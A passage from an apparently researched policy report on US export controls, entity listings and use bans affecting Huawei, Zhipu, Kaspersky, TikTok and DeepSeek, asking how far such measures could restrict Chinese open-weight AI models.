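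After the second stage, Huawei's revenue fell by 29 per cent in one year. Deccan Herald's *China's Huawei Technologies posts 2.2% growth in annual revenue* attributes the fall to the phone business, which had lost access to advanced chips and to Google's version of Android. According to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81% in Huawei's phone*, its phone shipments dropped by more than 81 per cent in 2021. Part of that drop came from Huawei's sale of its cheaper Honor brand in November 2020, because the 2020 total still included Honor's phones. But the sale was also a result of the cut-off, since Huawei could no longer get the parts to keep Honor going.

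Profit is a poor measure of how Huawei fared in this period. Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* shows a net profit of 113.7 billion yuan, partly from selling businesses, for the year in which revenue fell sharply. Huawei (2026) reported a profit of 68 billion yuan for 2025, on much higher revenue.

Huawei's revenue has grown every year since 2021, according to Xinhua Silk Road and later annual reports, and Fortune (2025) described the company as thriving. By 2025 its revenue was only 1 per cent below the 2020 peak, but this recovery does not mean that Huawei lost nothing. Its 2025 revenue was 23 per cent below the roughly 1,140 billion yuan it would have reached with modest growth of 5 per cent a year after 2020.

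Huawei's phone business also became much more concentrated in China. Peng reports in *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot* that Huawei led the Chinese market in 2025 for the first time in five years, narrowly ahead of Apple. It shipped 46.7 million phones there, about a fifth of its worldwide shipments in 2019. Growth has come partly from cheaper models. In the second quarter of 2025, Huawei's worldwide shipments rose by 22 per cent, but the average price fell by 29 per cent, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Struggled in Smartphone Upselling in Q2 2025* (2025).

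Huawei could pay for its recovery because it kept most of its other customers. It spent 22.4 per cent of its revenue on research in 2021, and TechNode's *Huawei sees 22.4% revenue growth in 2024 while profits fall 28%* (2025) puts the share at 20.8 per cent for 2024. A startup with large losses would find it much harder to pay to replace everything it had lost.

The 2020 rules damaged Huawei because they reached the foreign factories that made its chips, and because every phone needs its own processor. But a developer needs no new chips when people download a model it has published.

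### What Huawei kept of Android

Google publishes Android's core operating system as open-source code, which anyone may copy and change. It licenses its own apps and services separately, including the Play Store, Maps and the system that many apps use to send notifications. The Entity List stopped Google from providing these services for new Huawei models. In September 2019 Huawei launched its Mate 30 phone with open-source Android and without Google's apps.

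Huawei could keep using the open-source part of Android, and download each new version Google published, because export rules mostly exclude published code. In China this was nearly enough, since Google's services had long been unavailable there and Chinese phone makers ran their own app stores. European buyers expected the Play Store and Google Maps, and many of them bought another brand.

Huawei then built its own replacement, HarmonyOS. More than 220 million Huawei devices ran it by the end of 2021, according to the company's annual report. The early phone versions used open-source Android code and ran Android apps, but Huawei dropped that compatibility in HarmonyOS 5, released in 2024. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices ran HarmonyOS 5 or 6, and Huawei's store offered more than 350,000 apps and services, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum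 in annual report* (2026). So Huawei took about five years to move its phones off Android, and for much of that time it depended on open-source code from an American company.

Huawei's loss of Google's apps, but not of open-source Android, is the closest parallel to open weights. A model's published weights correspond to open-source Android, and the developer's paid service, technical support and commercial licence correspond to Google's apps. A government can cut off the service, support and licence, but it has little control over the published weights.

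Huawei, however, was a listed company using American code, whereas a listed Moonshot would be publishing weights for users elsewhere. A listing would be even harder to use against those weights, because the users need not supply anything to Moonshot. They would also lose less than Huawei did, since K3 on a company's own server still writes code and answers questions, while a phone without an app store is much less useful.

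For anyone who relies on open weights, the parallel with Android is weakest on updates. Google kept publishing new versions of Android after Commerce listed Huawei, but a model developer in serious financial trouble might stop publishing new models, and its old ones would gradually fall behind.

### Seven years on the list: SenseTime and iFlytek

Commerce added AI companies to the Entity List soon after Huawei. In October 2019 it listed SenseTime, known for facial recognition, and iFlytek, known for speech recognition. They were among 28 Chinese organisations that Commerce accused of involvement in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Both companies later began developing large language models.

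Their revenues have since diverged. iFlytek's more than doubled, from about 10 billion yuan in 2019 to about 23 billion in 2024. SenseTime's rose from about 3 billion to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to about 3.8 billion by 2024. The same measure applied to both companies, so it cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that SenseTime had depended heavily on Chinese city governments, which cut their spending on its systems.

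In December 2021 the US Treasury also barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares, just before the company was due to sell them in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale, brought in more Chinese investors and completed it before the end of the month.

iFlytek is the better precedent on chips. Since 2023 it has worked with Huawei to train its Spark language models on Huawei's Ascend processors. A listed company can therefore train a language model on Chinese hardware, though Spark has attracted far less attention abroad than the leading open-weight models. By then the listing was no longer the main obstacle. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to the whole of China, which left listed and unlisted developers in much the same position.

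### Zhipu before and after

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, is a closer match for Moonshot, as a Beijing startup that trains large language models and publishes many of their weights. Commerce put the company and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List on 16 January 2025, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that the company had all the core technology it needed (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*).

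| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Open models | GLM-4-9B (June 2024) | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September 2025), GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
| Licence | Commercial users of GLM-4-9B had to register | GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 are free for almost any use |
| Revenue, first half of the year | 45 million yuan (2024) | 191 million (2025), 954 million (2026) |
| Loss, first half of the year | 1.24 billion yuan (2024) | 2.36 billion (2025), 2.07 billion (2026) |
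| Cash from financing, first half of the year | 816 million yuan (2024) | 2.17 billion (2025) |

Zhipu's licences became more generous after Commerce added it to the Entity List, though the listing is probably not the reason. Four days after the listing, DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that let anyone use it commercially, and R1's success put pressure on every Chinese rival to match those terms.

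Zhipu also continued to raise money. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put well over a billion yuan into the company. Zhipu then went public in Hong Kong at a valuation of HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). In September 2026 it raised about $5 billion more, including about $2 billion from new shares, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).

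Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast After USD5 Billion* (2026) traces the share price from HK$116.20 in January to a peak of HK$2,980 on 26 June and then down to HK$740 in mid-September. Even after that 75 per cent fall, the shares were worth more than six times their original price, so investors evidently did not regard the Entity List as a fatal problem. But a price this volatile is a poor measure of how much the entity listing cost the company.

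In the prospectus for Zhipu's Hong Kong sale, its directors said that the entity listing had caused no material harm because the company had not relied on items covered by American export rules. They expected no such harm in the near future either, provided that Washington did not widen the rules. This statement deserves more weight than the company's first response, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

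Zhipu may still have trained its models on American chips, because it rents much of its computing. In the first half of 2025, its five largest suppliers all sold it computing services and together accounted for half of its purchases. Export rules did not treat renting a server as receiving its chips, so Zhipu could have used many Nvidia chips without receiving a controlled item.

The prospectus treated losing that option as a greater risk, warning that American limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies could seriously harm the business. It mentioned the Remote Access Security Act. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres abroad now restricts some of these rentals.

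After its January 2025 listing, Zhipu may have been in a similar position to Huawei in its first year on the Entity List, when the formal penalty was in place but the company could still get its most important supplies. The November rule could be the second stage, and it also applies to Zhipu's unlisted rivals. Because of the rule's grace period, any damage is unlikely to appear in company accounts before mid-2027.

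A shortage of computing power would hurt Zhipu more now than it would have at the time of the listing. The company used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines. In the first half of 2026, 86.5 per cent of its revenue came from its online platform, where it runs the models for paying customers, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). That business grew more than 28-fold in a year. Osawa's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai's API Sales Surge in First Half* puts total revenue for the half-year at $142 million. Caixin reported that by August, recurring revenue was running at an annual rate of $1.6 billion.

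Zhipu needs more computing capacity for each online customer it adds. If it runs short, it has to turn customers away or let the service slow down. But because the weights of GLM-5.2 are public, those customers can switch to a host in another country that has chips to spare. Cutting off Zhipu's supplies would then cost it revenue while the model kept spreading through other companies.

### What Zhipu's rivals can reveal

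Zhipu did not fall visibly behind Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, which were still not on the Entity List in early December 2026. This suggests that the listing did not cripple it. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank among the top three in the world on a major benchmark. Moonshot's K3 followed a month later. MiniMax began trading in Hong Kong the day after Zhipu and raised a broadly similar sum.

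This is good evidence against a large and rapid effect. A developer that had lost something essential in January 2025 would be very unlikely to have a leading model 17 months later. But comparing one listed company with three unlisted ones cannot reveal a smaller effect. Suppose the listing delayed each new GLM model by two months. Nobody outside the company would notice, because release dates vary by more than that for other reasons, such as failed training runs and the timing of rivals' launches.

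Zhipu's links to the Chinese state may have made Commerce more likely to list it, and the same links brought in money from city governments after the listing. A developer without such backers might have done worse.

The rivals also had time to prepare, since any Chinese lab could see that it might be listed next. They may have found new suppliers or bought chips early, which would make the gap between listed and unlisted companies smaller than it would have been without the threat. The strictest chip controls apply to all four companies and may be slowing all of them, so the comparison can only show the additional effect of an Entity List entry.

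Commerce listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, in March 2025 along with 79 other organisations. According to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*, the stated reason was its role in developing AI models and advanced chips for military use. The academy has continued to publish models, including Emu3.5, an image and text generator released in October 2025. It has no sales for a listing to reduce, so its releases are the best available measure of the listing's effect, but there is no good way to know what else it might have built without the listing.

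The same round of listings included six subsidiaries of Inspur, China's largest server maker. This could affect developers that are not on the list. If Inspur cannot get American parts, a lab that buys Inspur servers may have to wait longer or pay more for them.

### Replacing American chips

Since its own cut-off, Huawei has become an important supplier of AI chips to other Chinese companies. It was already selling its Ascend chips in 2021, and it claimed in its annual report for that year that more than 20 Chinese cities were planning or building computing centres based on them. The American rules helped create this market, because Chinese buyers who cannot rely on Nvidia have reason to accept a somewhat worse chip whose supply Washington cannot easily cut off.

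Zhipu is one of the developers making the change. In January 2026 it released GLM-Image, an image generator it said was trained entirely on Huawei hardware. In August TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reported that the company was adding more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips. By then its online platform had nearly seven million registered users, about two million more than in early July.

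Zhipu probably wanted many of those chips to serve its customers, which is easier than training. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and because the chips must constantly exchange results, a slow connection or a software fault can hold up all of them. Answering customers' questions is easier to split among small groups of chips that work independently. A developer can therefore move its customers onto Chinese chips first and save its scarce American ones for training. If Zhipu is doing this, the 50,000 chips show progress but do not prove that it could train its next flagship model without Nvidia.

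Switching also takes engineering work. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a developer has to adapt it for each new make of chip and find out why some operations run slowly. Zhipu had started early, and claimed in its prospectus to have achieved compatibility with more than 40 chip platforms by June 2025.

The main limit is how many chips China can make. The rules that cut Huawei off from TSMC still apply, and Chinese factories lack the most advanced manufacturing equipment. The Information reported in November 2026 that Chinese AI companies faced a "dire future" as access to American chips tightened, which implied that there were not yet enough Chinese replacements.

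A supply cut-off therefore slows Chinese developers most in the first few years, before the alternatives improve. It may still be worth doing if those years matter most. But it also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers, whose chips will remain in use after Washington lifts its controls.

### Why developers give the weights away

A cut-off might indirectly limit the spread of weights by making developers less willing to publish them, but this would depend on why they publish.

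Many foreign companies do not trust a server in Beijing with their confidential documents, but some of them will run a Chinese model on their own machines. A Chinese developer can reach these customers only by publishing its model's weights, which is one reason to do so.

The chip shortage caused by American controls gives Chinese developers another reason to release their models' weights. Other companies can then run the models on their own hardware, so a model can become popular around the world without its developer having to supply the computing power.

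Price also matters. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, sees the release as part of an effort to win over users facing higher prices for the best American models. Zhipu's subscription plan cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Zhipu's shares jumped after the release, which suggests that investors thought giving away the weights was good business.

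Free weights also attract programmers, who build products on them and become familiar with the developer's models. The greatest success so far is Qwen, the model family of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) cites a Hugging Face report that counted more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. Download totals exaggerate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same file repeatedly, but a sevenfold lead over Google is too large to dismiss.

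Some of these users eventually pay. Alibaba sells access to Qwen through its own platform, and a customer who has tested the free version may prefer paying for access to buying servers. Publishing models also takes sales away from competitors. An AI investor quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) said the move to open models could shift future revenue away from closed American developers.

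### If foreign revenue disappeared

The Entity List does not stop foreigners from paying a developer. An asset freeze backed by secondary sanctions could stop at least those customers who depend on the dollar. The effect would vary widely between developers. MiniMax has earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China, while Zhipu told investors that its international website had generated no revenue up to June 2025.

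There are good reasons to think a developer would become less open. Giving away a model costs money, which the developer recovers from the minority of users who later pay for something. If foreign users can never pay, the developer has much less commercial reason to attract them. Chinese cloud companies could still use the free weights to sell the developer's model without paying for its training. A developer that depended entirely on Chinese customers might therefore decide not to release the weights of its best model.

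On the other hand, sanctions would reduce the business a developer loses by publishing its models. A developer that sells abroad loses some sales whenever a foreign host offers the same model at a lower price. Once sanctions have ended its foreign sales, foreign hosts can no longer take them. Publication can still bring the developer a reputation, improvements from outsiders, and engineers who want to work on a well-known project. If sanctions have also reduced its supply of chips, it has even more reason to let others run the model.

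Huawei's history gives some support to this second argument. After the cut-off it became more open with parts of its software. In 2021 it donated openEuler, a server operating system, to a Chinese open-source foundation, and it tried to attract outside developers to HarmonyOS. A company that has lost its foreign partners needs other people to build on its technology. However, Huawei could afford to open its software because it earned its money from equipment, while a model developer that opened its models would be giving away its main product.

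In the short run, developers that lose foreign revenue seem more likely to keep releasing open weights than to stop, especially while their Chinese rivals do the same. A lab that closed its models on its own would lose users to the others without reducing the supply of good open weights. Over several years the lost income could matter more, because developers need money to train models before they can publish them.

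Zhipu's record cannot settle the argument, because its listing never cut off foreign revenue. Alibaba's record is suggestive but not conclusive. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of "Chinese military companies", a label that mainly affects defence contracts and reputation. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Alibaba's shares fell by only 1.43 per cent that day in a weak market. Two months later the company announced that it would publish the weights of its most powerful model.

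That announcement also went against signs that Chinese developers were starting to hold back their best models. Alibaba had kept Qwen3-Max, its September 2025 flagship, closed while it published smaller models. But *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 3 August 2026 that the new Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would be available for download the following week. MiniMax announced an open release at about the same time.

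Alibaba and Moonshot now seem to favour publishing a model's weights after a short delay over keeping the model closed. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before it published the weights, and Alibaba planned a similar gap for Qwen3.8-Max. The delay makes the developer the only seller while interest in the model is highest. A longer delay would be an early sign that developers were becoming less willing to publish, and would give governments more time to act before the weights were released.

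The Chinese government could close these models much faster than lost revenue would. If it adopts the export controls on open weights that it was reportedly considering in July 2026, Chinese developers may have to keep their best models closed even when publishing them would be profitable.

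## Bans on use: Kaspersky, TikTok, telecom equipment and DeepSeek

Cutting off a developer's supplies does not stop people from using its existing models. Use bans restrict the people who run a product, and related bans restrict the companies that sell or distribute it. In the past decade the United States has used such bans against Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software, the Chinese video app TikTok, Chinese telecoms equipment and, most recently, DeepSeek's models. How well each ban worked depended on whether the product had to pass through a point the government could control, such as a purchasing office, an update server or an app store.

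### Kaspersky on government computers

Kaspersky is a Russian company that makes antivirus software, which needs deep access to a computer to inspect everything on it. American officials feared that the Russian government could exploit this access. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, using its power under a 2014 law to give agencies binding instructions about their computer security. The order did not cover national security systems.

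CISA's directive *BOD 17-01* gave agencies 30 days to look for Kaspersky software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to begin removing it. By mid-November, 96 of 102 agencies had reported back, and 15 per cent had found Kaspersky on their networks, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). At most of those agencies, the antivirus program had come preinstalled on computers bought in bulk. The six agencies that missed the deadline were very small and lacked the staff to check.

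Removal took longer than the timetable might suggest. The Washington Times (2018) reported that in May 2018, nearly eight months after the order, the Homeland Security Secretary described it only as "pretty advanced".

DHS had made compliance easier by exempting Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' products. An agency could search its computers for a short list of named programs without asking every supplier what its software contained. DHS also acted on risk alone. Its cybersecurity chief told Congress that the department had no conclusive evidence of a breach.

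### The 2024 ban on sales and updates

The 2017 order left Kaspersky free to sell to everyone else in the United States. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned those sales too, using a 2019 executive order that lets it block transactions in information technology from "foreign adversaries", which include Russia and China. International Trade Insights (2024) notes that this was the first such action under the 2019 order.

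The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) shows that the Kaspersky case took two years and ten months. The Justice Department asked for a review in August 2021, and Commerce subpoenaed Kaspersky in May 2022 and proposed a ban in October 2023. Kaspersky disputed the findings and offered changes to its American operations and staffing, which Commerce rejected because employees in Russia would still have had access to the software. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's K3 came out 18 months apart, so a case that started with the release of one model could easily end after several better ones had replaced it.

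The ban took effect in two steps. From 20 July 2024, Kaspersky could make no new agreements with Americans for the banned products. From 29 September it also had to stop updating the software of existing customers and shut down the online network that analysed suspicious files from their computers. Americans could no longer resell the software or build it into other products. The determination did not forbid anyone from using a copy they already had.

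It hardly needed to, because antivirus software needs constant updates. The program recognises much malicious software by comparing files with a library of known patterns, called signatures. Criminals produce new malicious programs every day, so a copy with September's signatures will miss many of the programs released in October. Outdated antivirus software may even be worse than none if its owner still trusts it.

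A language model has no such library to update. A copy of K3 that can write a sorting program in July can write the same program in December. Its training data will contain nothing about later events, and its information about programming tools will gradually go out of date. But users can give it recent documents or train it further without Moonshot's help. Most would keep using K3 until a better model appeared.

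Kaspersky could also directly change the software on its customers' machines. It arranged to transfer its American users, about one million according to SecurityWeek, to UltraAV, a little-known American brand. On 19 September it sent an update that replaced its own software with UltraAV. TechRadar's *US Kaspersky customers report replacement antivirus forcibly installed following ban* notes that users had no chance to accept or decline. One customer told the company that the new program "simply showed up", according to SC Media. Customers disliked the switch, but it removed a banned product from many private computers within days. Moonshot could not remove or replace downloaded copies of K3 this way, even if it wanted to cooperate with the US government.

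The ban ended Kaspersky's business in the United States and, as Notebookcheck points out, left customers elsewhere free to continue using the software.

### Sanctions on the executives

Commerce put three Kaspersky companies, two in Russia and one in Britain, on the Entity List when it announced the sales ban. The ban came from the separate power over information technology, but a banner that CISA later added to its page on the 2017 directive wrongly presents the ban as a result of the listing.

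The next day the Treasury froze the assets of twelve senior Kaspersky Lab executives. It did not sanction the company, its parent, its subsidiaries or its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*.

The omission of Eugene Kaspersky was important because he is the majority owner, according to Commerce's determination, and freezing his assets would have frozen the whole company's. That would have barred Americans even from dealings that Commerce had left open, including purely informational training and advice, and disrupted the transfer of customers to UltraAV. Officials could use the same approach to penalise the managers of a Chinese lab without cutting off everyone who uses its models, provided they first checked who owned the lab.

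### Using the Commerce power against a model

Commerce could use the same power against a Chinese AI developer, but it would have to identify a foreign interest in the transactions it wanted to stop. For Kaspersky, it cited the Russian company's intellectual property and its licence agreements with users. Moonshot's commercial licence for K3 would provide a similar basis, while a permissive licence would provide a weaker one.

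Commerce would also need to explain convincingly what the danger is. Kaspersky's programs ran at the core of the operating system and constantly exchanged data with servers that employees in Russia could access. Moonshot's online service raises comparable questions about data, but a downloaded copy of K3 does not.

A rule for a whole category of products would avoid a separate investigation of each company. According to FR Tracker, Commerce's final procedures for reviewing individual transactions took effect in February 2025. Commerce had issued a category rule for internet-connected cars a month earlier. That rule bans certain software from companies linked to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027 to give manufacturers time to find replacements. It exempts open-source software if anyone can read, change and share the complete source code.

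Model weights would probably not meet that definition, because people cannot read them the way they read code. Still, the exemption suggests a workable distinction for AI. Commerce could restrict a Chinese company's continuing control over a model inside a car or a power plant, but apply different rules to a fixed copy that an American company has examined and runs itself.

### TikTok and the app stores

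Courts had blocked the 2020 attempt to ban TikTok under emergency powers, so Congress passed a statute, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. It gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell. If ByteDance did not sell by then, app stores could no longer offer or update TikTok, and hosting companies could no longer support it. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who reached the app as a result of a violation. TikTok had about 170 million American users, which put the theoretical maximum at $850 billion.

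The statute thus put the burden on a handful of large American companies. It did not punish anyone for watching a video.

The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, relying on the government's interest in preventing China from collecting data about large numbers of Americans. That reasoning would support a law against a Chinese chatbot that stores its users' conversations in Beijing, but it would apply much less to downloaded weights, because a model running on a private machine collects no data for its developer.

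These control points proved strong, but also easy for a president to waive. TikTok shut itself down in the United States late on 18 January, and Apple and Google removed it from their stores. Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law, and the service returned within a day. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores only on 13 February, after the Justice Department assured them that it would not prosecute them.

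For those 25 days, existing users could watch videos but could not reinstall or update the app from the stores. TikTok partly got around this on 7 February by offering Android users the installation file on its own website. If a download site removed an open-weight model, the developer or anyone else with a copy could do the same.

Trump's first order suspended enforcement for 75 days, and four more orders extended the delay into January 2026. On 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline, a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. The software company Oracle and two investment firms took 15 per cent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the 20 per cent stake by owners in China that the statute treats as foreign control.

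The law changed who owned TikTok's American business, even though the president refused to enforce it on time. ByteDance controlled the service, including the accounts, the servers and the right to supply the app, so it had something to sell. By contrast, selling Moonshot to American investors would give them control over its next model but would not recall existing copies of K3.

The statute is also poorly suited to AI models in general. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, it covers apps and websites that have more than a million monthly users and let people share content with each other. It might cover a social app built on a Chinese model if a Chinese-controlled company ran the app, but it would not cover the weights alone, because nobody operates them until a user or host puts them on a computer.

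DHS purchasing guidance lists a separate, simpler prohibition on TikTok that covers federal government and contractor technology. This prohibition resembles the later DeepSeek order more closely than the divestment law does.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The telecoms ban concerned physical equipment, which officials can count. It still took far longer and cost far more than Congress had planned.

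A March 2020 law required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to publish a "Covered List" of equipment and services that threaten national security. The FCC can list a product only if Congress or a national security agency has found it to be a threat. The first list, published in March 2021, named Huawei and ZTE, which make network equipment, and three Chinese makers of cameras and radios. Carriers may not spend certain federal subsidies on listed products. Since late 2022, the FCC has also refused to authorise new models of listed equipment, which makes them illegal to sell in the United States.

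For more than five years after the first list, stores could keep selling some listed equipment that the FCC had already approved. The FCC (2026) tentatively concluded that it should ban imports and marketing of equipment that had joined the list by 2024. CAICT's *FCC issues ban to clean up historically authorized products*, a notice from a Chinese state research institute, gives 16 July 2026 as the start of the ban. The FCC deferred the ban for some security equipment until it had defined "critical infrastructure".

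Removing equipment already in use was harder. Many small rural carriers had bought Huawei and ZTE gear because it was cheap, and they could not afford to replace it. Congress set aside $1.9 billion to reimburse them, but the FCC approved costs of about $4.98 billion, so it could at first pay just under 40 per cent of each carrier's claim.

The shortfall slowed the work. In May 2024 the FCC told Congress that almost 40 per cent of the carriers in the programme could not finish without more money. Congress let the commission borrow the missing $3.08 billion that December, nearly five years after the original law. In the meantime, some carriers had delayed ordering new equipment, so the old gear stayed in their networks.

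Replacing a Chinese AI model should usually cost much less than replacing telecom equipment. A company that reaches its model through a standard software interface can often switch by changing a few settings and testing the results. Switching would cost more if the company had trained the model further on its own material, or if the replacement were much more expensive. But a model inside an office program is harder for an inspector to find than a radio on a rural mast, so proving that an AI model has been completely removed may be harder than paying for the removal.

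### The DeepSeek order

DeepSeek faced several narrower restrictions before the federal order. The Commerce Department banned the app from its own devices in March 2025, according to Global Trade Alert. New York State banned it from government devices and networks (Farrell, 2026, *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*). Farrell also lists a Navy instruction, but the Navy later said its warning reflected existing limits on the use of all public AI services, including ChatGPT, for official work (Thubron, 2026, *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*).

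The wider ban is based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces to the 2017 Kaspersky directive. The act created an interagency council to identify risky suppliers and recommend that the government stop buying from them or remove their products.

The government first used the act in 2025, against the Swiss software company Acronis. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) notes that the order covered only contracts involving the intelligence agencies and certain systems for highly sensitive information. The order took effect on 11 July, but the government did not publish it until 18 September.

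DHS followed the same pattern with DeepSeek and applied the law to many more agencies. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order on 24 July 2026, after a recommendation from the council. It appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October, 88 days later. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces.
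- They must remove those products from their systems immediately, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".
- An agency that wants an exception has 60 days to ask in writing and must show a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential function. CISA decides.
- Until they have finished, DHS encourages agencies to monitor network traffic and watch for data leaving their systems.

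Bot Mutiny points out that the notice leaves the start of the 60 days unclear. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. The agencies may well have received the order in July, but their software suppliers may not have known about it. A small supplier could have learned that its product was unacceptable only after its customer had lost the chance to request an exception.

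The order does not cover national security systems or systems for the most sensitive intelligence. A December 2025 law had already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The general rules in the eCFR do not require non-federal organisations to remove a product, except for federal contractors and subcontractors covered by an order. A bank can therefore run DeepSeek on its own servers, but a company that builds software for a federal agency needs to check what that software contains.

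The order could also lead the FCC to add DeepSeek to its Covered List. The FCC must update the list when the council makes a "specific determination" about a security risk, according to Mondaq. It is unclear whether the DeepSeek recommendation is such a determination, or whether a language model is a communications product. The FCC has treated Kaspersky's software as a communications product, and in September 2024 it banned the use of that software in telecoms equipment, according to TechRadar. If it treated DeepSeek similarly, a manufacturer that built a DeepSeek model into a router might be unable to sell the router in the United States.

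### What "developed using" might mean

The clause on third-party products is the main difference from the 2017 Kaspersky directive and causes the most difficulty. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) quotes a press report on the question of whether "developed using" covers only products that keep sending requests to a DeepSeek model or also any program written with DeepSeek's help.

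The order clearly covers some products an agency might buy, such as a travel-booking tool that sends employees' questions to DeepSeek's servers in China. Its wording also appears to cover a document search program that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia. On a broad reading, it could cover a translation program that uses an American model its maker trained on DeepSeek's answers, and a payroll program that contains no AI but one of whose programmers used DeepSeek to fix a bug. The payroll program, however, would present no obvious danger after an ordinary security review.

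DHS had good reason to cover more than DeepSeek-branded products. The Kaspersky experience showed that agencies often acquire software without choosing it, and a ban limited to those products would miss every American product built on DeepSeek's weights. But asking suppliers whether their product runs a DeepSeek model or contacts DeepSeek's servers would be more practical, since they can answer that much more reliably than whether any of their programmers ever used one. Even then, agencies would depend heavily on suppliers' honesty, because it can be hard to detect which base model a product uses.

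Gateways, which are services that give customers access to many models through a single connection, add another complication. According to the report on Slashdot, some gateways choose a provider automatically, so an agency might use DeepSeek without meaning to. An agency can reduce this risk by approving a short list of models and hosts and blocking the rest, which is also much easier than searching every employee's computer for a copy of the weights.

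### The Pentagon's purchasing bans

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. It is known as the 1260H list, after a section of the 2021 defence authorisation act, and it affects what the department buys. Companies on the list can still do business with private American customers.

A ban on new Pentagon contracts with companies on the list took effect on 30 June 2026. From 30 June 2027, the Pentagon must also stop buying their products through other suppliers, although the law exempts components.

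Alibaba joined the list that same June. The government had first published an updated list in February 2026, then withdrawn it. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026) reports that Alibaba planned to sue over its inclusion and that Baidu, a Chinese search and AI company, "categorically rejects" its own.

The Pentagon does not appear to be a large customer of Alibaba, so the direct ban probably costs the company little. The 2027 rule might matter more to American software companies that use Alibaba's Qwen models. They could argue that a model inside a larger program is only a component and therefore exempt. A supplier that sold Qwen as its main product would have a weaker argument. The list would not stop a university or a private company from downloading the weights.

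Of the two federal bans, the DeepSeek order applies to civilian agencies and covers products built with DeepSeek's technology, while the 1260H rules apply to military purchases and may allow some embedded Qwen models. A contractor that sells the same program to both civilian and military agencies would have to follow both sets of rules, and many would probably find it simpler to avoid Chinese models in all government work.

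### Where the control points are

The table compares a Chinese developer's own online service with weights that a user has already downloaded.

| Control point | Earlier use | Developer's online service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central servers | TikTok | Users need them for every answer | Not needed |
| Updates | Kaspersky | The developer can change the service at any time | Not needed, though an old model gradually falls behind |
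| App stores and download sites | TikTok | Can stop new installations of the app | Can make new copies harder to find, but existing copies still work and people can share them |
| Hosting companies | TikTok | Can withdraw their computers | Matter to users who cannot run the model themselves |
| Approval of equipment | Huawei and ZTE | Rarely relevant | Relevant only if a manufacturer builds the model into a device that needs approval |
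| Purchasing offices | Kaspersky, DeepSeek | Can refuse to pay for it | Can reject products that contain it, but a free download leaves no purchase record |
| An organisation's own computers | Kaspersky, TikTok, DeepSeek | Can block the site and app | Can forbid and search for the files |

Bans on use can work for organisations that control their own computers. A federal agency can limit what its employees install, inspect its networks and discipline anyone who breaks the rules. The US government has no comparable control over computers in private homes, and none over most computers abroad.

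### Do the stated risks apply offline?

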